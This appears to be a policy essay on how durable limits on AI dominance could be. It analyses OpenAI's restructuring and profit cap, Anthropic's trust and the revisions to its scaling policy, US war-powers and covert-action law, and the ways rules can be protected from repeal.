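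OpenAI's need for money explains the removal of its profit cap better than competition does. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured. The argument about competition is weak because many strong competitors would have made OpenAI less likely to earn the enormous profits that the cap redirected, so keeping the cap would have cost investors less.

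OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

Suppose the old terms had let investors and employees receive at most $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI became worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have got nothing from the cap, whereas under the new terms its 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. If OpenAI became worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have got $9 trillion under the cap, but its stake would be worth only $2.6 trillion, leaving aside the extra shares. So the new terms leave the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse off if OpenAI comes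 to dominate the economy, which is when the cap would have mattered most.

The real figures are harder to work out. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, complains in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI has disclosed neither the details of the old caps nor the full terms of the new right to shares. It also worries that this right gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed to caution.

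OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and could agree to drop the profit cap, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, could object. The nonprofit's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Pressure from the two officials helped to preserve that oversight, but they allowed OpenAI to remove the cap.

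### What outsiders can make OpenAI do

OpenAI accepted several conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a new mission for the company. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the memorandum alone.

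OpenAI can't drop these conditions by itself, the way it could drop an ordinary company policy. But they are weaker than they look, because nearly the same people run the nonprofit and the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also joined the company's board, though OpenAI promised to move one of the seven off it within a year. If the company's board approved something dangerous, most of the nonprofit directors who could overrule it would also sit on that board.

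Shareholders can also remove directors who put the mission first. Not For Private Gain explains that removal takes a two-thirds vote, and that shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to ownership, the nonprofit's 26% stake is too small to block such a vote. The memorandum also allows the nonprofit's board to give up the special shares that carry its control.

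Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board did use its greatest power once, when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was set to return, with most of the directors who had voted against him due to leave. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it could not make the decision last because the staff could ruin the company by leaving.

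### The promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that a late-stage race to build AGI would leave no time for safety.

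OpenAI decides whether a rival is safe enough and close enough for the promise in its charter to apply, so it could claim to honour the promise forever without acting on it. The attorneys general insisted that the restructured company publish the charter as the principles it uses to pursue its mission. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it is not there.

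In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out a new list of principles for OpenAI in April. He promised to resist the concentration of power, and expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to solve safety problems with governments and other AGI projects before going further. He did not mention stepping aside for a rival (Euronews, 2026), but he promised to be open about when, how and why the principles change. They may change often, since OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years, at one point removing the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026).

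OpenAI has not said it is withdrawing the charter's promise. An attorney general could cite the charter to argue that the nonprofit's directors had neglected their duties, but a rival company could not easily force OpenAI to help it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to divide control by giving a say over its board to people with no financial stake in the company, who would not profit if the company broke a promise. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who choose a growing number of directors and eventually a majority.

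The trustees can also help expose problems. In April 2026 Anthropic gave them the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve its choice of reviewers, and promised them regular briefings. The power to approve reviewers would be useful under a cap, because a company that is cheating should not be able to pick its own inspectors.

But the 2023 design also lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Investors have had no known reason to try this, but they would have one if the trustees enforced a cap that cost them hundreds of billions of dollars. Outsiders could do little to stop them. No charity controls Anthropic, so state attorneys general lack the kind of authority they have over OpenAI.

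### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated level of capability, and to pause training or deployment if those safeguards weren't ready. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, but did not need its agreement.

The policy did change the company's behavior. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which included new systems for blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said the cost was reasonable. That month it also narrowed the security standard for this level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, a change it called minor.

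The next levels looked much more demanding. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to follow the industry recommendations. The new version also replaces many of the old requirements with public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

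Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had moved slowly. One company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers. If Anthropic paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* discusses another justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold that carried burdensome requirements.

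According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic already had competitors when it made its commitments in 2023. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised the company for abandoning many of them, including a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion of the change, recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old policy as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it.

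Anthropic notes that California and New York have begun to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. This makes it harder to drop a safeguard quietly, but a developer can still weaken its safeguards by publishing a weaker framework.

Anthropic has good reasons not to bear a limit alone, but most of them would no longer apply if the cap also bound its rivals. Its new policy includes commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. However, a leader that sees a chance to win outright still has a reason to break a mutual cap, and its rivals' compliance improves that chance.

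Anthropic has since shown restraint that no rule required. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it finished an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards, ahead of its public goal of January 2027. These are good signs about the company's present intentions, but it can resume releases whenever it likes. It can also still use unreleased models for research, which matters more for dominance than releasing them to customers.

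### Limits on a president's power to strike

A state can divide control more firmly than a company can, because its legislature and courts have powers that the head of government did not give them. But American law leaves large gaps when a president wants to act quickly or in secret.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have started limited military action without its approval, citing their own powers under Article II. The War Powers Resolution then requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and generally to end hostilities within 60 days. Government lawyers have argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities", and that strikes on Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense. An AI-enabled first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, could be over before the president had to report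 it.

Patell and Guest suggest that Congress require the president to consult it before a first strike. They list bills from 2014, 2021 and 2023 that would have revised the law on war powers, but none passed. Such a requirement would also need careful wording. The 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. A strike carried out by machines in an afternoon would arguably meet neither condition.

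A president could also use covert action, in which the government tries to hide its role. The law normally requires the president to notify the congressional intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can inform only the "Gang of Eight", a small group of congressional leaders from both parties, and can withhold notice from the full committees beyond 180 days by telling the group that those circumstances continue. The president can also give no advance notice and inform the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest would replace that phrase with a fixed deadline, abolish the extension beyond 180 days, and sometimes require notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees as well.

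Secret weapons raise a similar problem. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology in special access programmes, and the defence secretary can restrict information about some of them to a few leaders and staff of the relevant congressional committees. Patell and Guest propose ending this exception for weapons developed with AI. They warn that rivals might take the reform as a sign that such weapons were coming, which could encourage a race or an attack.

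The government could also make rules for its own use of AI, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specifications. Patell and Guest propose that it then audit any removal of that safeguard, give few people access to models without it, and change the specifications only through a public process. An official who wanted to misuse the AI would then need more help and leave more evidence.

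By themselves, these reforms are closer to a promise of good conduct than to a cap. They would still help enforce a cap, because members of Congress who knew about a secret programme could object to it or reveal it. But they would be much less reassuring to a rival that thought Congress also wanted to dominate it.

### Limits that begin at a threshold

OpenAI's promise to help a rival and Anthropic's original policy were both if-then commitments, which take effect only when AI reaches a certain point. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, argued in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that people who disagree about the future can agree on such commitments. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year gets safeguards then, while someone who doubts that it will ever arrive expects to pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky later supported Anthropic's new policy and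 said that the company's earlier strategy of making specific commitments had been a mistake.

If-then commitments are easy to accept but hard to keep because a company gets much of the benefit early and bears the loss only if AI reaches a set threshold. Suppose a company would lose 100 by keeping a limit once AI reached the threshold, and it thinks there is a 10% chance of that. The expected loss is 10, so the company signs in return for benefits worth 20, such as a better reputation and easier recruitment. If AI does reach the threshold, the company has already had much of that benefit and now stands to lose 100. It will keep the limit only if it would lose even more by abandoning it.

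A limit that requires sacrifices from the first day is harder to get a company to accept, but more likely to last. Investors who dislike it can stay away, employees get used to it, and outsiders learn early whether the company complies. The company also doesn't face the full sacrifice all at once, which would give everyone a reason to reconsider the limit.

Unfortunately, a cap works much like an if-then commitment even if it is in force from the start. A ceiling of 60% does not constrain an actor with 40%, just as OpenAI's profit cap cost its investors nothing until their returns approached it. A cap would probably last longer if some of its burdens began at once, such as inspections or the storage of chips abroad. Outsiders should also do the measuring, since Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for a company to judge whether it has reached a threshold that will cost it money.

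### Who can repeal the rule

Whoever can make an internal rule can usually repeal it. Anthropic rewrote its own policy, OpenAI dropped its profit cap, and a president could revoke a predecessor's order against first strikes. Such a rule wouldn't stop a determined leader, but it might slow one down and give others time to object.

The rule is harder to repeal if an outsider can enforce it in court. California's memorandum with OpenAI works this way, as AT&T's consent decree did, and the state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows it is willing to sue OpenAI. But voters choose California's attorney general, and a later one could agree to end the memorandum. If competition law allowed it, companies could instead agree to a cap in a contract with one another, so that the rivals with the most to lose could sue. Neither arrangement would do much to restrain a federal government that took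 over a company and used its AI.

Supermajorities can protect a rule or undermine it, depending on who has the votes. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders can act against the people who are supposed to protect the mission. A supermajority requirement is safer when the people who benefit from the rule have enough votes to block its repeal. An amendment to the US Constitution would be the most durable cap, because repealing it would take another amendment ratified by three-quarters of the states, but adopting it would be just as hard.

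A state could also write a treaty into its domestic law. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own, but a statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it. In 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A law to enforce a cap could restrict withdrawal in the same way and make it a crime for officials to help exceed the cap. Subordinates would then have a legal reason to refuse orders to exceed it, although a president can pardon federal crimes. A later Congress could still repeal the statute by an ordinary vote, and a foreign rival would probably have no right to enforce it in an American court.

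Congress could make a breach even harder by funding the government's AI computing power for only a year at a time, and only up to the agreed share. The Constitution already sets a similar limit for the army, which Congress cannot fund for more than two years at a time. To exceed the cap, a president would need Congress to vote for more money, and could not rely on it failing to act. A rival would still be in danger if the president and Congress decided to break the cap together.
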